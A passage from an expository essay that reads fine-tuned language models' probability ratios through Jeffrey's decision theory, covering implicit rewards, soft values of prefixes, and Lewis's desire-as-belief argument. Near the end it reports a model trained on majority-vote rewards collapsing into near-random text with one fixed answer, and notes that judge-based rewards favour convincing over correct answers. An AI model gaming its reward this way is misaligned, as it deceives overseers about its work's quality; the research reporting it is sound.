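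### Why the ratio averages

Write $u(y) = \exp(r(y)/\beta)$ for the weight of an output, so that the ideal tuned probability is $\pi(y) = p_0(y)\,u(y)/Z$. For any set of outputs $A$ with a positive base probability,

$$\pi(A) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{y \in A} p_0(y)\,u(y) = \frac{p_0(A)}{Z}\sum_{y \in A} p_0(y \mid A)\,u(y).$$

The last sum is Jeffrey's formula for the desirability of $A$, with the base distribution as the credence function and the weights as the values of worlds. Therefore

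$$\frac{\pi(A)}{p_0(A)} = \frac{V(A)}{Z}.$$

$Z$ is the average weight of all the outputs, so it is the desirability of the tautology, the proposition that the model produces some output. The ratio is the desirability of $A$ on a scale where the tautology has desirability 1. If an output's weight is its level of goodness, the ratio is also Broome's expected goodness on that scale.

In the example with three outputs, the base probabilities were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the weights were 1, 2 and 4, and $Z$ was 1.9.

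| Set of outputs | $p_0$ | $\pi$ | $\pi/p_0$ | $V$ | $V/Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.263 | 0.526 | 1 | 0.526 |
| First or second | 0.8 | 0.579 | 0.724 | 1.375 | 0.724 |
| First or third | 0.7 | 0.684 | 0.977 | 1.857 | 0.977 |
| Second or third | 0.5 | 0.737 | 1.474 | 2.8 | 1.474 |
| Any | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.9 | 1 |

"First or second" has a higher tuned probability than the third output but a much lower ratio (0.724 versus 2.105), which matches its lower average weight.

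The ratio also works when an answer has several phrasings. Suppose a base model asked for the most populous country in North America gives "Canada" a probability of 0.70, "United States" 0.12, "USA" 0.10 and everything else 0.08. Tuning changes these to 0.35, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.10. "Canada" is still the most probable text, but its ratio is 0.5. "United States" and "USA" each have a ratio of 2.5, and their combined ratio is also 0.55 / 0.22 = 2.5. Splitting "USA" into versions with and without full stops would not change these ratios, provided both versions received the same reward.

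Ratios don't have to sum to 1, so two headache drugs can both score highly. But the average ratio across all outputs, weighted by base probability, must be 1. Every ratio is therefore 1 when all the answers to a prompt are equally excellent, and also when they are all equally useless. The ratio compares an answer with what the base model would otherwise have produced and doesn't measure absolute quality.

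### Two conditional probabilities

Imagine a filter that draws outputs from the base model and keeps some of them at random. It keeps the first output a quarter of the time, the second half of the time, and the third always, so the chances of keeping them are proportional to their weights. Out of 1,000 draws, we should expect roughly these results:

| Output | Drawn | Kept | Share of all kept outputs | Share of its own draws that the filter keeps |
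|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 500 | 125 | 0.263 | 0.25 |
| Second | 300 | 150 | 0.316 | 0.50 |
| Third | 200 | 200 | 0.421 | 1.00 |
| First or second | 800 | 275 | 0.579 | 0.344 |
| Any | 1,000 | 475 | 1 | 0.475 |

Let $G$ be the proposition that the filter keeps the output. The fourth column contains $P(A \mid G)$, the probability of the output given that the filter keeps it, and these are exactly the tuned probabilities. The last column contains $P(G \mid A)$, the probability that the filter keeps the output given that it is $A$, and these are proportional to desirability. Bayes' theorem connects them:

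$$\frac{\pi(A)}{p_0(A)} = \frac{P(A \mid G)}{P(A)} = \frac{P(G \mid A)}{P(G)}.$$

People often confuse $P(A \mid G)$ with $P(G \mid A)$. Most pupils who win school prizes are right-handed, because most pupils are right-handed, but that doesn't mean a right-handed pupil will probably win a prize. The occurrence and goodness readings rest on the same mistake, because $P(A \mid G)$ is the share of good outputs that are $A$, not a measure of how good $A$ is. The problems with adding, with rival phrasings and with several good answers all come from this confusion, since the values of $P(A \mid G)$ for the different outputs must sum to 1, while those of $P(G \mid A)$ need not.

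The mistake can completely reverse a ranking. Doubling $\beta$ in the example makes the lowest-reward output the most probable and the highest-reward output the least probable, but the ratios (0.755, 1.068 and 1.510) still increase with reward.

The proposition $G$ is already familiar in machine learning under other names. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) describes an approach that treats choosing actions as a problem of inferring probabilities. The approach computes the probability that a course of action is optimal given its first step, then uses this to derive the probability of each step given that the course of action is optimal. Cohen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Policy Optimization*, apply the idea to language models that write programs. A program that passes all its tests gets a reward $r$ of 0, and any other program gets −1. They introduce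 a yes-or-no variable, which they call "success" or "optimality", and set the probability of "yes" for each output at $\exp(r/\beta)$. The ideal tuned distribution is then the base distribution conditional on success.

A probability can't be greater than 1, so this construction needs rewards that are never positive. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that one can shift any bounded reward to meet this requirement without changing the optimal policy. In the filter, the shift corresponds to dividing all the weights by 4, so that the best output has a chance of 1.

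Korbak and colleagues also use the right conditional probability when they call the tuned distribution a posterior. They describe the evidence as the assumption that the model is optimal with respect to the reward. On that assumption, the tuned probability of $A$ is the posterior credence that $A$ occurs. It isn't the posterior credence that $A$ is good, because the assumption already implies that whichever output occurs is optimal.

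Calling $G$ "success" is an idealization. With Cohen and colleagues' rewards and a $\beta$ of 1, a program that fails its tests still has a "success" probability of $\exp(-1)$, or about 0.37. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, it is about 0.00005. So $G$ comes close to meaning "passes the tests" when $\beta$ is small, and otherwise it is an artificial proposition defined to have the right probabilities. This doesn't affect the claim that the ratio is proportional to an expected value, but we shouldn't treat $P(G \mid A)$ as anyone's considered credence that $A$ is good.

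The ratio reading has the form of Lewis's desire by necessity, with one proposition $G$ for all outputs. Lewis's proofs are against views that need a separate goodness proposition Å for each $A$, and the ratio reading doesn't need one. Nissan-Rozen's triviality result isn't an obstacle either, because $G$ comes from the reward used to tune one model, and other models can have a different $G$.

### Implicit rewards

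The method in *Direct Preference Optimization* relies on the ratio. The assumed odds that a person prefers one answer to another depend only on the difference between their rewards, so when Rafailov and colleagues write each reward in terms of the ratio, $Z$ cancels and leaves

$$\text{odds}(y_1 \text{ over } y_2) = \left(\frac{\pi(y_1)/p_0(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)/p_0(y_2)}\right)^{\beta}.$$

In the example with $\beta = 1$, the odds that a person prefers the third output to the first are 2.105 to 0.526, or four to one. Developers can therefore adjust the network directly until its ratios predict the choices people made, without first fitting a separate reward model. Calculating the implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi/p_0)$, requires both the base model and the tuned one, so the tuned network doesn't represent a reward by itself.

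Since only differences in reward matter, many reward functions fit the same choices and the same tuned distribution. The implicit reward is the one that makes $Z$ equal to 1 for every prompt. The tautology then has an implicit reward of 0, just as it has a desirability of 0 on Jeffrey's scale. Under this convention, implicit rewards for different prompts aren't comparable. An answer with an implicit reward of 0 may be excellent if the base model always answers that question well, or worthless if it never does.

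*From $r$ to $Q^*$* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) extends the account to tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model writes one at a time. In reinforcement learning, a Q-function scores an action by the total future reward expected from it. The paper shows that any language model's scores for the next token are an optimal Q-function for *some* reward, if the Q-function includes the penalty for diverging from the base model. The model's probabilities don't determine these scores uniquely, since adding the same number to all of them changes the Q-function and the reward but not the probabilities.

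In one illustration, they took a correct summary of an online post about a job interview and introduced two mistakes, changing a salary offer from 38k to 250k and an entry-level position to a management position. They then calculated $\beta \log(\pi/p_0)$ for each token. The values changed mainly at the incorrect words, although the model had learned only from people's judgements of whole summaries. They present this as a qualitative observation rather than a measurement.

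Their general result makes the ratio reading easy to apply, but it also shows that the formal match proves little. For any two distributions $p_0$ and $\pi$ that give every output a positive probability, the ratio obeys Jeffrey's averaging formula, even if someone tuned the model by adding random numbers to its parameters. Cohen and colleagues similarly prove that the values they calculate from the ratio at each token are consistent with one another whatever the network's parameters are, so errors show up only when one compares the final value with the actual reward. These results don't establish whether a real model's implicit rewards are accurate, and *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) suggests in its title that they may be poor.

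The logarithm also averages differently from the ratio. The three ratios in the example average exactly 1 when weighted by base probability, but their logarithms average −0.157. The average logarithm is always negative when the two distributions differ, because it equals $-\mathrm{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, \pi)$. Rafailov and colleagues use this result in the 2024 paper to explain why preferred answers often become less probable during preference training. Developers commonly train the base model on the preferred answers beforehand, so the average implicit reward of those answers starts at zero and has to fall as the tuned model moves away from the base model.

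By the tuning formula, the most probable output is the one with the highest value of $r(y) + \beta \log p_0(y)$, which penalizes outputs with low base probability. A search for the most probable output may therefore not find the best one. This is why the first output was the most probable when $\beta$ was doubled, despite having the lowest reward.

### Soft values of unfinished answers

Developers often want to score an answer before the model has finished it. A prefix, such as "Yes, but", stands for the set of all outputs that begin with it, so the formula for the ratio applies:

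$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(A)}{p_0(A)} = \beta \log V(A) - \beta \log Z.$$

The first term on the right is called the soft value of the prefix. *W2S-AlignTree* (2025) derives the same decomposition, with the second term as a baseline that depends only on the prompt.

The soft value is not the expected reward. Let $\beta$ be 1, and suppose that one prefix always leads to a reward of 1, while another leads to a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability if the base model completes the answer. Both have an expected reward of 1. The safe prefix has a soft value of $\log e = 1$, but the gamble has a soft value of

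$$\log \frac{e^0 + e^2}{2} \approx 1.43.$$

A third prefix that guarantees a reward of 1.2 has a higher expected reward than the gamble but a lower soft value. The size of the bonus for risk depends on $\beta$:

| $\beta$ | Soft value of the gamble |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 1.24 |
| 1 | 1.43 |
| 0.5 | 1.66 |
| 0.1 | 1.93 |

As $\beta$ grows, the soft value approaches the average reward of 1, and as $\beta$ shrinks toward zero, it approaches the maximum of 2.

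None of this violates Jeffrey's theory, which lets a person value worlds however she likes. If she values outputs at $\exp(r/\beta)$, she is risk-seeking about reward, and the ratio correctly gives her desirabilities. Someone who values outputs at $r$ ranks every pair of complete outputs the same way she does but can rank prefixes differently. So the ratio measures expected goodness only if goodness is the exponential of the reward. A developer who designed the reward so that an output scoring 2 is twice as good as one scoring 1 has no reason to accept that assumption.

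Some of the literature blurs this distinction. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the ratio to score the steps of a mathematical solution. It proves that the score of a prefix is an "exponential average" of the final reward, and concludes that the score is "an exact expectation" of that reward. The paper's next proposition contradicts this, because it places the score between the expected and the maximum reward, reaching the expected reward only as $\beta$ goes to infinity. The score is actually $\beta$ times the logarithm of the expectation of $\exp(r/\beta)$.

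Yuan and colleagues do have a practical reason to want a score between the two. Developers usually label a step by letting a model complete the solution several times and recording either the proportion of correct completions or whether any completion was correct. Yuan and colleagues argue that the proportion makes a good step look too weak when the model is poor at finishing hard problems, while a single lucky success makes a step look too strong. An intermediate score might avoid both errors. Where it falls between the two still depends on $\beta$, which they set to 0.05. If a right answer had a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, a step from which the base model succeeds 1% of the time would have a soft value of 0.77 at that setting, and one from which it succeeds half the time would have 0.97.

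The expected reward also depends on which model finishes the answer. In the gamble with $\beta = 1$, tuning raises the probability of the better ending from 0.5 to 0.88, so the tuned model's expected reward after that prefix is 1.76. The soft value of 1.43 overestimates the base model's expected reward and underestimates the tuned model's. *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024) describes the same quantity as soft optimism about the base model's completions and soft pessimism about the tuned model's. The soft value equals the tuned model's expected reward from that point on minus the penalty for diverging from the base model, which is 0.33 here.

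The ratio equals $P(G \mid A)/P(G)$, so recovering $P(G \mid A)$ requires $P(G)$, the base model's overall chance of success on the prompt. Cohen and colleagues estimate this chance before training by sampling from the base model. Starting from $\beta \log P(G)$, they add $\beta \log(\pi/p_0)$ for each token to get $\beta \log P(G \mid A)$ for the prefix. When the network is imperfectly trained, the total is sometimes above 0, which would mean a probability greater than 1, so they clip it.

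According to *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026), existing implementations put the logarithm of the prefix's ratio through a sigmoid, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and use the result as the probability that a reasoning step is correct. A ratio of 1 always becomes a probability of 1/2, whether the problem is easy or nearly impossible. And since the ratios of complete answers must average 1, they can't all be above 1. So even when the base model always solves a problem correctly, this method can't give every answer a probability above 1/2. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* instead scores only the tokens of the current step, which measures how much that step changes the chance of success.

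Another option is to estimate something like $P(G \mid A)$ directly. *TRACE* (2026) does this for agents that gather evidence over many steps to find a known right answer. It uses a frozen copy of the model from before training to calculate how probable the right answer is, given the transcript so far. The score is the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's initial average log-probability per token and its current one. If that average rises from −2 to −1, the ratio is 2 and the score is about 0.69. The calculation doesn't use the tuned model's probabilities, so an action doesn't score higher just because the tuned model is likely to take it.

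### Text that the model has already written

Suppose the second and third outputs in the example begin with the same word, and the first doesn't. The model now writes that word. Both the base model and the tuned model condition on the text so far, which rules out the first output.

| | Ratio before the word | Ratio after the word |
|---|---|---|
| The shared opening word | 1.474 | 1 |
| Second output | 1.053 | 0.714 |
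| Third output | 2.105 | 1.429 |

The opening word was good news, but once it has been generated, the tuned and base models both give it a probability of 1, so its ratio is 1. A tautology has the same ratio, as Bradley and Stefánsson's argument about old news requires. The second output was slightly better than average before the opening word was generated, but it is now the worse of the two remaining outputs, so it has become bad news.

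Each ratio in the last column is the earlier ratio divided by 1.474. Taking logarithms turns the division into subtraction, so the new score of $B$ is the old score of "$A$ and $B$" minus the old score of $A$. Schwarz gave the same rule for someone who moves the zero of her desirability scale whenever she learns something.

Machine-learning researchers use both of the conventions that the philosophers disagreed about. Cohen and colleagues' running total keeps the zero at its starting point, so the opening word still gets credit after the model has written it, as Invariance requires. *AgentRM* (2025), which trains reward models for agents, scores each action by the change in the running total, so the zero moves at every step. Scores under one convention can be converted to the other by adding or subtracting, and the same continuation is best under both. So the fact that the ratio is one after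 $A$ occurs fits Bradley and Stefánsson's view but isn't evidence against Invariance.

### One set of preferences, two credence functions

The derivation of the ratio used the base distribution as the credence function. The tuned distribution can play that role instead, if desirability changes with it. Let the credence in $A$ be $\pi(A)$ and its desirability be $-p_0(A)/\pi(A)$. Jeffrey's formula holds for this pair too, because averaging $-p_0(y)/\pi(y)$ over the outputs in $A$, with tuned probabilities as the weights, gives

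$$\sum_{y \in A} \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(A)} \cdot \left(-\frac{p_0(y)}{\pi(y)}\right) = -\frac{p_0(A)}{\pi(A)}.$$

The new desirability is minus one divided by the old ratio, so it rises whenever the ratio rises. The pairs $(p_0, V)$ and $(\pi, -p_0/\pi)$ therefore rank all sets of outputs in the same order.

| Set of outputs | Credence $p_0$ | Desirability $\pi/p_0$ | Credence $\pi$ | Desirability $-p_0/\pi$ |
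|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.526 | 0.263 | −1.900 |
| First or second | 0.8 | 0.724 | 0.579 | −1.382 |
| Any | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Second | 0.3 | 1.053 | 0.316 | −0.950 |
| Third | 0.2 | 2.105 | 0.421 | −0.475 |

Both desirability columns rank the outputs from worst at the top to best at the bottom, but the first output is more probable than the third under one credence function and less probable under the other. The preferences alone therefore don't determine which is the agent's credence function.

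This is an instance of a general feature of Jeffrey's theory. In the 1960s the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved which preference orderings the theory can represent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he assumed that one can divide every proposition into smaller ones without end, for instance by adding the results of coin tosses. Besides the averaging axiom, he needed one called Impartiality, which Jeffrey admitted was there "because we need it". It provides a test for equal probability. If you are indifferent between $A$ and $B$, you prefer $C$ to both, and no two of them can be true together, then you can compare "$A$ or $C$" with "$B$ or $C$". If you are indifferent between those too, you must think $A$ and $B$ equally probable. If you thought one of them less probable, you would prefer its combination with $C$, because $C$ would account for more of that combination's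 probability. The axiom requires the test to give the same result for every suitable $C$.

Preferences don't settle the credences because the test only compares propositions that are equally desirable. If two sets of outputs have the same ratio, they have equal base probabilities exactly when they have equal tuned probabilities, so both distributions pass. The distributions can differ only about propositions that are not equally desirable, where the test doesn't apply. According to the encyclopedia, the credences are guaranteed to be unique only if the person's preferences are unbounded, which roughly means there is no limit to how good or bad things can get. A model with a finite list of outputs and finite rewards doesn't meet this condition.

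Samet and Schmeidler (2019) say that Bolker's axioms guarantee that the ratio of two measures can represent the preferences. A measure adds over separate sets, as a probability does. Tuning supplies two measures, $\pi$ and $p_0$. The preference ordering alone doesn't determine which two measures to use.

Abram Demski's blog post *Probability Is Real, and Value Is Complex* gives a geometric account of the freedom that remains. It represents each proposition as an arrow whose horizontal coordinate is its probability and whose vertical coordinate is its probability times its desirability, so the arrow's slope is the proposition's desirability. If $A$ and $B$ can't both be true, the arrow for "$A$ or $B$" is the sum of their arrows. Stretching, shearing or rotating the whole diagram preserves the order of the slopes, as long as it doesn't produce a mirror image and all the probabilities stay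 positive. If desirability is the ratio, the arrow for $A$ has coordinates $(p_0(A), \pi(A))$. Rotating it 90° clockwise gives $(\pi(A), -p_0(A))$, whose slope is $-p_0(A)/\pi(A)$.

Rotated beliefs can be strange, as Demski's own example shows. You can take a path to the left or to the right, and there are two equally probable worlds. In one, the left path leads to a golden city (value 1) and the right path to bandits (−1). In the other, the right path leads to a pleasant village (0.5) and the left path to a swamp (−0.5). Left is the better choice, and it remains so if you rotate the diagram by 30 degrees. But going left is now evidence that you are in the world with the swamp, whose probability given that you go left rises from 1/2 to about 3/4.

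A reader's comment on the post compares these rotations to the "risk-neutral" probabilities that traders use to price financial contracts. Suppose one house in a thousand burns down each year, and owners willingly pay $450 to insure a $300,000 house. Dividing the price by the value of the house gives a probability of 0.0015, which combines how likely a fire is with how badly people would need the money. That number is useful for pricing insurance but would be a poor forecast of how many houses will burn. Another commenter objects that preferences alone give no reason to call one component "probability", and argues that it's better to start from requirements on belief.

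We can estimate a language model's probabilities by counting its outputs, without relying on preferences. Someone predicting what the base model will write should use the base distribution as her credence function, and someone predicting the tuned model should use the tuned distribution. Switching between these distributions while keeping the same values can change her preferences. If the three outputs are valued at their weights of 1, 2 and 4, "first or third" has a desirability of 1.857 under the base distribution, below the second output's 2, but 2.846 under the tuned distribution. The ratio of tuned to base probability still ranks the second output higher. It therefore measures how welcome news about the base model's output would be, and someone waiting for the tuned model's answer may have different preferences.

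Either distribution can serve as the credence function, but desirability depends on both. If the tuned probabilities were still 0.263, 0.316 and 0.421 but the base probabilities were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the ratios would be 2.63, 1.58 and 0.60, and the first output would be the best. In an apparent exception, Yuan and colleagues could leave out the base model with little or no loss of accuracy when they built their scorer from a Llama model that already had preference training. Leaving it out treats all the candidates as equally probable under the base model, which may have been close enough for the solutions they compared. In the example about North America, the same assumption would put "Canada" first.

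## Whether Lewis's updating argument applies to a trained model

Lewis's 1996 proof is about one person who changes her mind. It requires an earlier and a later credence function, something she learns in between, and a goodness proposition Å that means the same before and after. A trained model has many probability distributions, and it isn't obvious which of them could count as earlier and later states of one mind.

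### One prompt and many

A frozen model with one prompt supplies only one distribution. Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 as the answer to the question about the job offer. Lewis allowed that some proposition may have a credence equal to the desirability of "Yes" at that moment, so the updating argument can't refute the goodness reading of a single distribution. (The objections about adding probabilities and about several good answers still apply, but they don't involve learning.)

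The goodness reading is a stronger claim when it covers many prompts. Even then, unrelated prompts prove nothing, because "'Yes' is a good answer" means one thing for a job offer and another for the question whether whales are fish. Lewis's argument needs prompts that ask the same question with different information, such as a question about the job offer asked with and without a paragraph on the employer's finances. "'Yes' is a good answer" can then keep its meaning while the probabilities change. A defender who lets the meaning change with each prompt has adopted Hájek and Pettit's indexical version of desire-as-belief and needs an independent rule for what the sentence means each time.

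### Adding text to the prompt

Suppose the answer to a question is either "Yes" or "No", and the credence that "Yes" is correct is 0.6. A developer may add one of two equally likely notes to the prompt. The encouraging note raises the credence to 0.9 and the discouraging note lowers it to 0.3, so the average is still 0.6, as conditionalization requires. To make the goodness reading as true as possible, suppose also that the model answers "Yes" with exactly these probabilities, and that its choice carries no information about the correct answer beyond what the note contains. A correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer is worth 0.

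| Situation | Probability of "Yes" | Credence that "Yes" is correct | Desirability of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model answers without a note | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| The model will read a note, but nobody knows which | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| The model has read the encouraging note | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| The model has read the discouraging note | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

We can check the second row with 100 hypothetical runs for each note. With the encouraging note, the model answers "Yes" 90 times and is right 81 times. With the discouraging note, it answers "Yes" 30 times and is right 9 times. So 90 of the 120 "Yes" answers are correct, or 0.75. Learning that the model will answer "Yes" is good news partly because it suggests that the note is encouraging.

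Lewis's argument predicts this mismatch. Because the three numbers agree after either note, they can't all agree beforehand. The evidence is also ordinary, and nobody has to learn anything like "$A$ or Å".

Going from the first row to the third or fourth isn't learning in Lewis's sense, because the proposition $A$ changes. In the first row, $A$ is that the model answers "Yes" to the short prompt, and in the others it is that the model answers "Yes" to a longer one. Lewis's proof keeps $A$ the same, so the earlier state has to be the second row. A frozen model can seem to escape the argument if we start from the first row instead, because without a note the answer can't be evidence about a note, and the three numbers agree. A defender can consistently reply that the reading covers only complete prompts, but must then give up any claim about how desirable an answer is to someone who doesn't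 yet know the whole prompt.

A second difficulty is that tuned probabilities may not change by conditionalization at all. Suppose the base model gives each answer a probability of 1/2, and the developer tunes it with a reward of 1 for correct answers and a penalty weight $\beta$ of 0.1. The ideal tuned probability of "Yes" is then 0.88 without a note, more than 0.999 with the encouraging note and 0.02 with the discouraging one. If these were credences that "Yes" is correct, the first would have to equal the average of the other two, which is 0.51. The credences behind the rewards do meet this condition, since 0.6 is the average of 0.9 and 0.3, but the tuning formula pushes each of them toward 0 or 1 by a different amount.

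Lewis's proof assumes that credences update by conditionalization, so it doesn't apply directly to a tuned model's probabilities if they don't update this way. But this barely helps the case for reading them as credences about goodness, because the desire-as-belief thesis is about rational credences, and by the usual Bayesian standard such probabilities aren't rational credences in a fixed proposition.

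### Further training

Training changes a model's distribution but not the prompt, so $A$ can stay the same. But Lewis considered only changes that come from learning, with the values of worlds held constant. If a developer stops rewarding short answers and starts rewarding detailed ones, long answers become more probable. On the goodness reading, this looks like a change in values, so a mismatch between the old and new numbers would not be a counterexample of Lewis's kind. Training on recent news articles is more like learning facts, though adjusting a network's parameters need not have the same effect as conditionalizing on what the articles report.

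Tuning on a reward has a better claim to be conditionalization. On Korbak and colleagues' account, the ideal tuned distribution is the base distribution conditional on success. In the example with three outputs, the chances of success were 0.25, 0.5 and 1. If success has a value of 1 and failure 0, these chances are also the outputs' desirabilities before tuning. After conditioning on success, all three outputs have a desirability of 1, because the output succeeds in every remaining world, but their tuned probabilities are 0.263, 0.316 and 0.421. Someone who had learned that the output would succeed, whichever it was, would have no reason to hope for one output over another. So if tuning is learning, the differences between tuned probabilities can't be differences in desirability.

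### The model's own words

As a model writes, its own earlier words become part of the text it conditions on. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) argues that a model should not treat these words as it treats the user's. The user's words are observations that can be evidence about things the user knows, whereas the model's words are actions, and choosing them gives the model no new information about facts that were already settled.

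In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert who knows the arrangement always opens the box with the prize. A model learns from many such episodes to predict what the expert does and what happens next. When the expert opens box 1, the model correctly predicts a prize.

Now suppose the model chooses a box itself by sampling from its predictions, without information about the arrangement. It picks box 1 with probability 1/2. If it conditions on its choice as it would on the expert's, it predicts a prize with certainty, whichever box it picked. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. To avoid it, they treat the choice as an intervention, which cuts its link to the hidden arrangement. The probability of a prize then stays at 1/2.

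The two calculations match the two kinds of desirability from the debate about Newcomb's problem. Let the prize be worth 1 and the frog 0, and let Å be the proposition that the prize is in box 1. In the model of the expert, opening box 1 has a news value of 1, because the expert opens it only when the prize is there. Its causal desirability is 1/2, which is also the credence in Å. So the causal version of the desire-as-belief thesis holds here, and Lewis's version fails before anyone learns anything. Intervening on the choice leaves the credence in Å unchanged. This is the causal counterpart of independence that Williams derives, and it is harmless here because the contents of the boxes are already settled.

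Conditioning on success can mislead in the same way. If a model picks box 1 and then conditions on success, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 1. Ortega and colleagues warn more generally that choosing a goal is itself an action, so a planner that conditions on reaching its goal can draw false conclusions about hidden facts.

They also simulated a game with five slot machines, the best of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The model imitates an expert who plays the best machine 60% of the time. When the model conditioned on its own choices, it settled on an inferior machine in two of three runs. In one of those two, it played the same bad machine in 19 of 20 rounds, as if each play were a new recommendation from the expert. When it treated its choices as interventions, it ended up playing mostly the best machine in all three runs.

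A standard language model doesn't mark who wrote which words. Ortega and colleagues imagine a restaurant's ordering system that writes that cheeseburgers are on the menu and later repeats this despite the customer's corrections. The problem is small when the user's text already settles the relevant facts. In other cases, they propose training in which an expert shows what she would have written wherever the model has written something of its own. Without such training, a rise in the probability of "Yes" after the model has written three paragraphs in favour of "Yes" may not reflect any evidence.

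### Answer keys and graders

A prompt can contain evidence that links what happens to what is good, like the evidence in Lewis's four-cell example. Suppose the model answers "Yes" to 60% of 1,000 questions like the one about the job offer, "Yes" is correct for 60%, and the model's answers are independent of the correct ones. If a developer removes the 160 questions to which the model correctly answers "No", she can truthfully add to each remaining prompt that either the model will answer "Yes" or "Yes" is correct.

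| | All 1,000 questions | Remaining 840 |
|---|---|---|
| Share that the model answers "Yes" | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Share for which "Yes" is correct | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Share of "Yes" answers that are correct | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Share of "No" answers that are correct | 0.40 | 0 |

The first two rows still agree after the removal, so the probability of "Yes" can still be the credence that "Yes" is correct. But it can no longer be identified with the desirability of "Yes", in the third row, which is now lower. The contrast is clearer for "No". Its probability and the credence that it is correct are both 0.29, although every "No" that the model gives is wrong.

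Ordinary evidence about a fixed answer key doesn't have this effect. Someone wrote the key before the model answered, and once the whole prompt is known, the randomly sampled answer provides no further information about the key, at least to someone who has all the information that the model has. The output and its correctness are then independent, as facts and values are in Bradley and List's product construction. A further fact about the question changes the credence that "Yes" is correct and the desirability of "Yes" by the same amount.

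The output may instead influence the grader. Suppose a human judge reads the model's argument for its answer and then decides whether "Yes" is the better answer. She favours "Yes" with probability 0.9 after an argument for "Yes" and 0.3 after an argument for "No". If the model answers "Yes" 60% of the time, the credence that she will favour "Yes" is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66.

| | Credence that the choice is good | News value | Causal desirability |
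|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1, in the model of the expert | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| "Yes", with a fixed key | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| "Yes", with an influenced judge | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Switching to causal desirability saved the thesis in the box case, but it doesn't help with the judge, because the answer does affect her verdict. Ortega and colleagues likewise note that in their own example, if the choice came first and determined where the prize was, intervening on the choice would have the same result as conditioning on it. A defender could still take Å to be the conditional claim that the judge would favour "Yes" if the model argued for it, and the credence in that claim is 0.9. But a reward based on such verdicts trains the model to give answers it can make convincing, and nothing in the example makes those answers correct.

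### Rewards from the model's own answers

Some training methods compute the reward from the model's own outputs. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train models on questions without using the correct answers. For each question they sample 64 responses and take the most common final answer as the label. A response gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 otherwise. This raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model, from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition. The model's average over four benchmarks rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although its score fell slightly on the one made up of science questions.

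Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, reward confidence instead of agreement. Their score, self-certainty, is high when the model's next-token probabilities are far from uniform. They trained another small Qwen model on mathematics problems, using self-certainty as the only reward and adding a small divergence penalty.

| Training | Mathematics (MATH500, %) | Writing code (LiveCodeBench, %) |
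|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4 | 9.3 |
| Correct answers | 63.6 | 8.5 |
| Most common answers | 63.6 | 8.6 |
| Self-certainty | 61.2 | 15.3 |

These methods are working examples of agent-relative goodness. In *TTRL*, the "good" answer is the one the model currently gives most often, so it can change as the model changes. Lewis's proof doesn't apply, because Å isn't fixed. The voting rule sets in advance how Å is determined, so no one has picked Å afterwards to fit the numbers.

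The equality between probability and credence still fails at the start. Suppose the most common answer has a probability of 0.4 and no other answer comes close. Anyone who has seen a large sample is almost certain which answer is the most common, so her credence that this answer is "good" is nearly 1. Training then raises the answer's probability toward that credence. If each round follows the ideal tuning formula with $\beta = 1$ and takes the previous round's model as its new base, the odds of the rewarded answer grow by a factor of 2.718 per round. Its probability goes from 0.40 to 0.64, 0.83 and 0.93, and approaches 1. Probability and credence in goodness agree when the model is certain of its answer, which is one of the degenerate cases that Arló-Costa, Collins and Levi said the thesis allows.

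Training can push the model's probability for the most common answer above the credence we should have that the answer is correct. Suppose we know only that the most common answer to questions of this kind is right 70% of the time. Our credence that it is right should stay at 0.7 throughout training, while the model's probability passes 0.7 on the way to 1. The vote is some evidence, much as doing a sum several times is, but rewarding its result repeatedly counts the same evidence many times.

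Accuracy can still improve, and Zuo and colleagues offer an explanation. When they began training on AIME 2024, the most common answer was right for only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the rewards matched those the true answers would have given. The model's mistakes were so scattered that most wrong responses also differed from the wrong label, and so correctly earned 0. But rewards can be mostly accurate and still favour a wrong answer. If 11 of 64 responses to a question share a wrong answer, 3 are right and the other 50 are all wrong in different ways, the reward is accurate for those 50, or 78% of the responses, but the 11 wrong responses earn 1 and the 3 right ones earn 0.

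Zuo and colleagues also found that the votes became more accurate during training, and that a trained model's single answers beat the original model's majority votes, so training did more than copy the first vote. Improvement on some questions evidently helps the model with others, and during that phase its probabilities may follow correctness more closely than before.

The improvement doesn't always last. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, also used majority votes as rewards, and at first this worked about as well as training on true answers. On a set of 17,398 competition problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three quarters of what training on true answers eventually achieved, and then collapsed. At the same moment, the self-assigned reward jumped, and the model began producing nearly random text followed by almost the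 same final answer for every prompt. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this policy is optimal, because the answers of a model that always gives the same one always match the majority vote.

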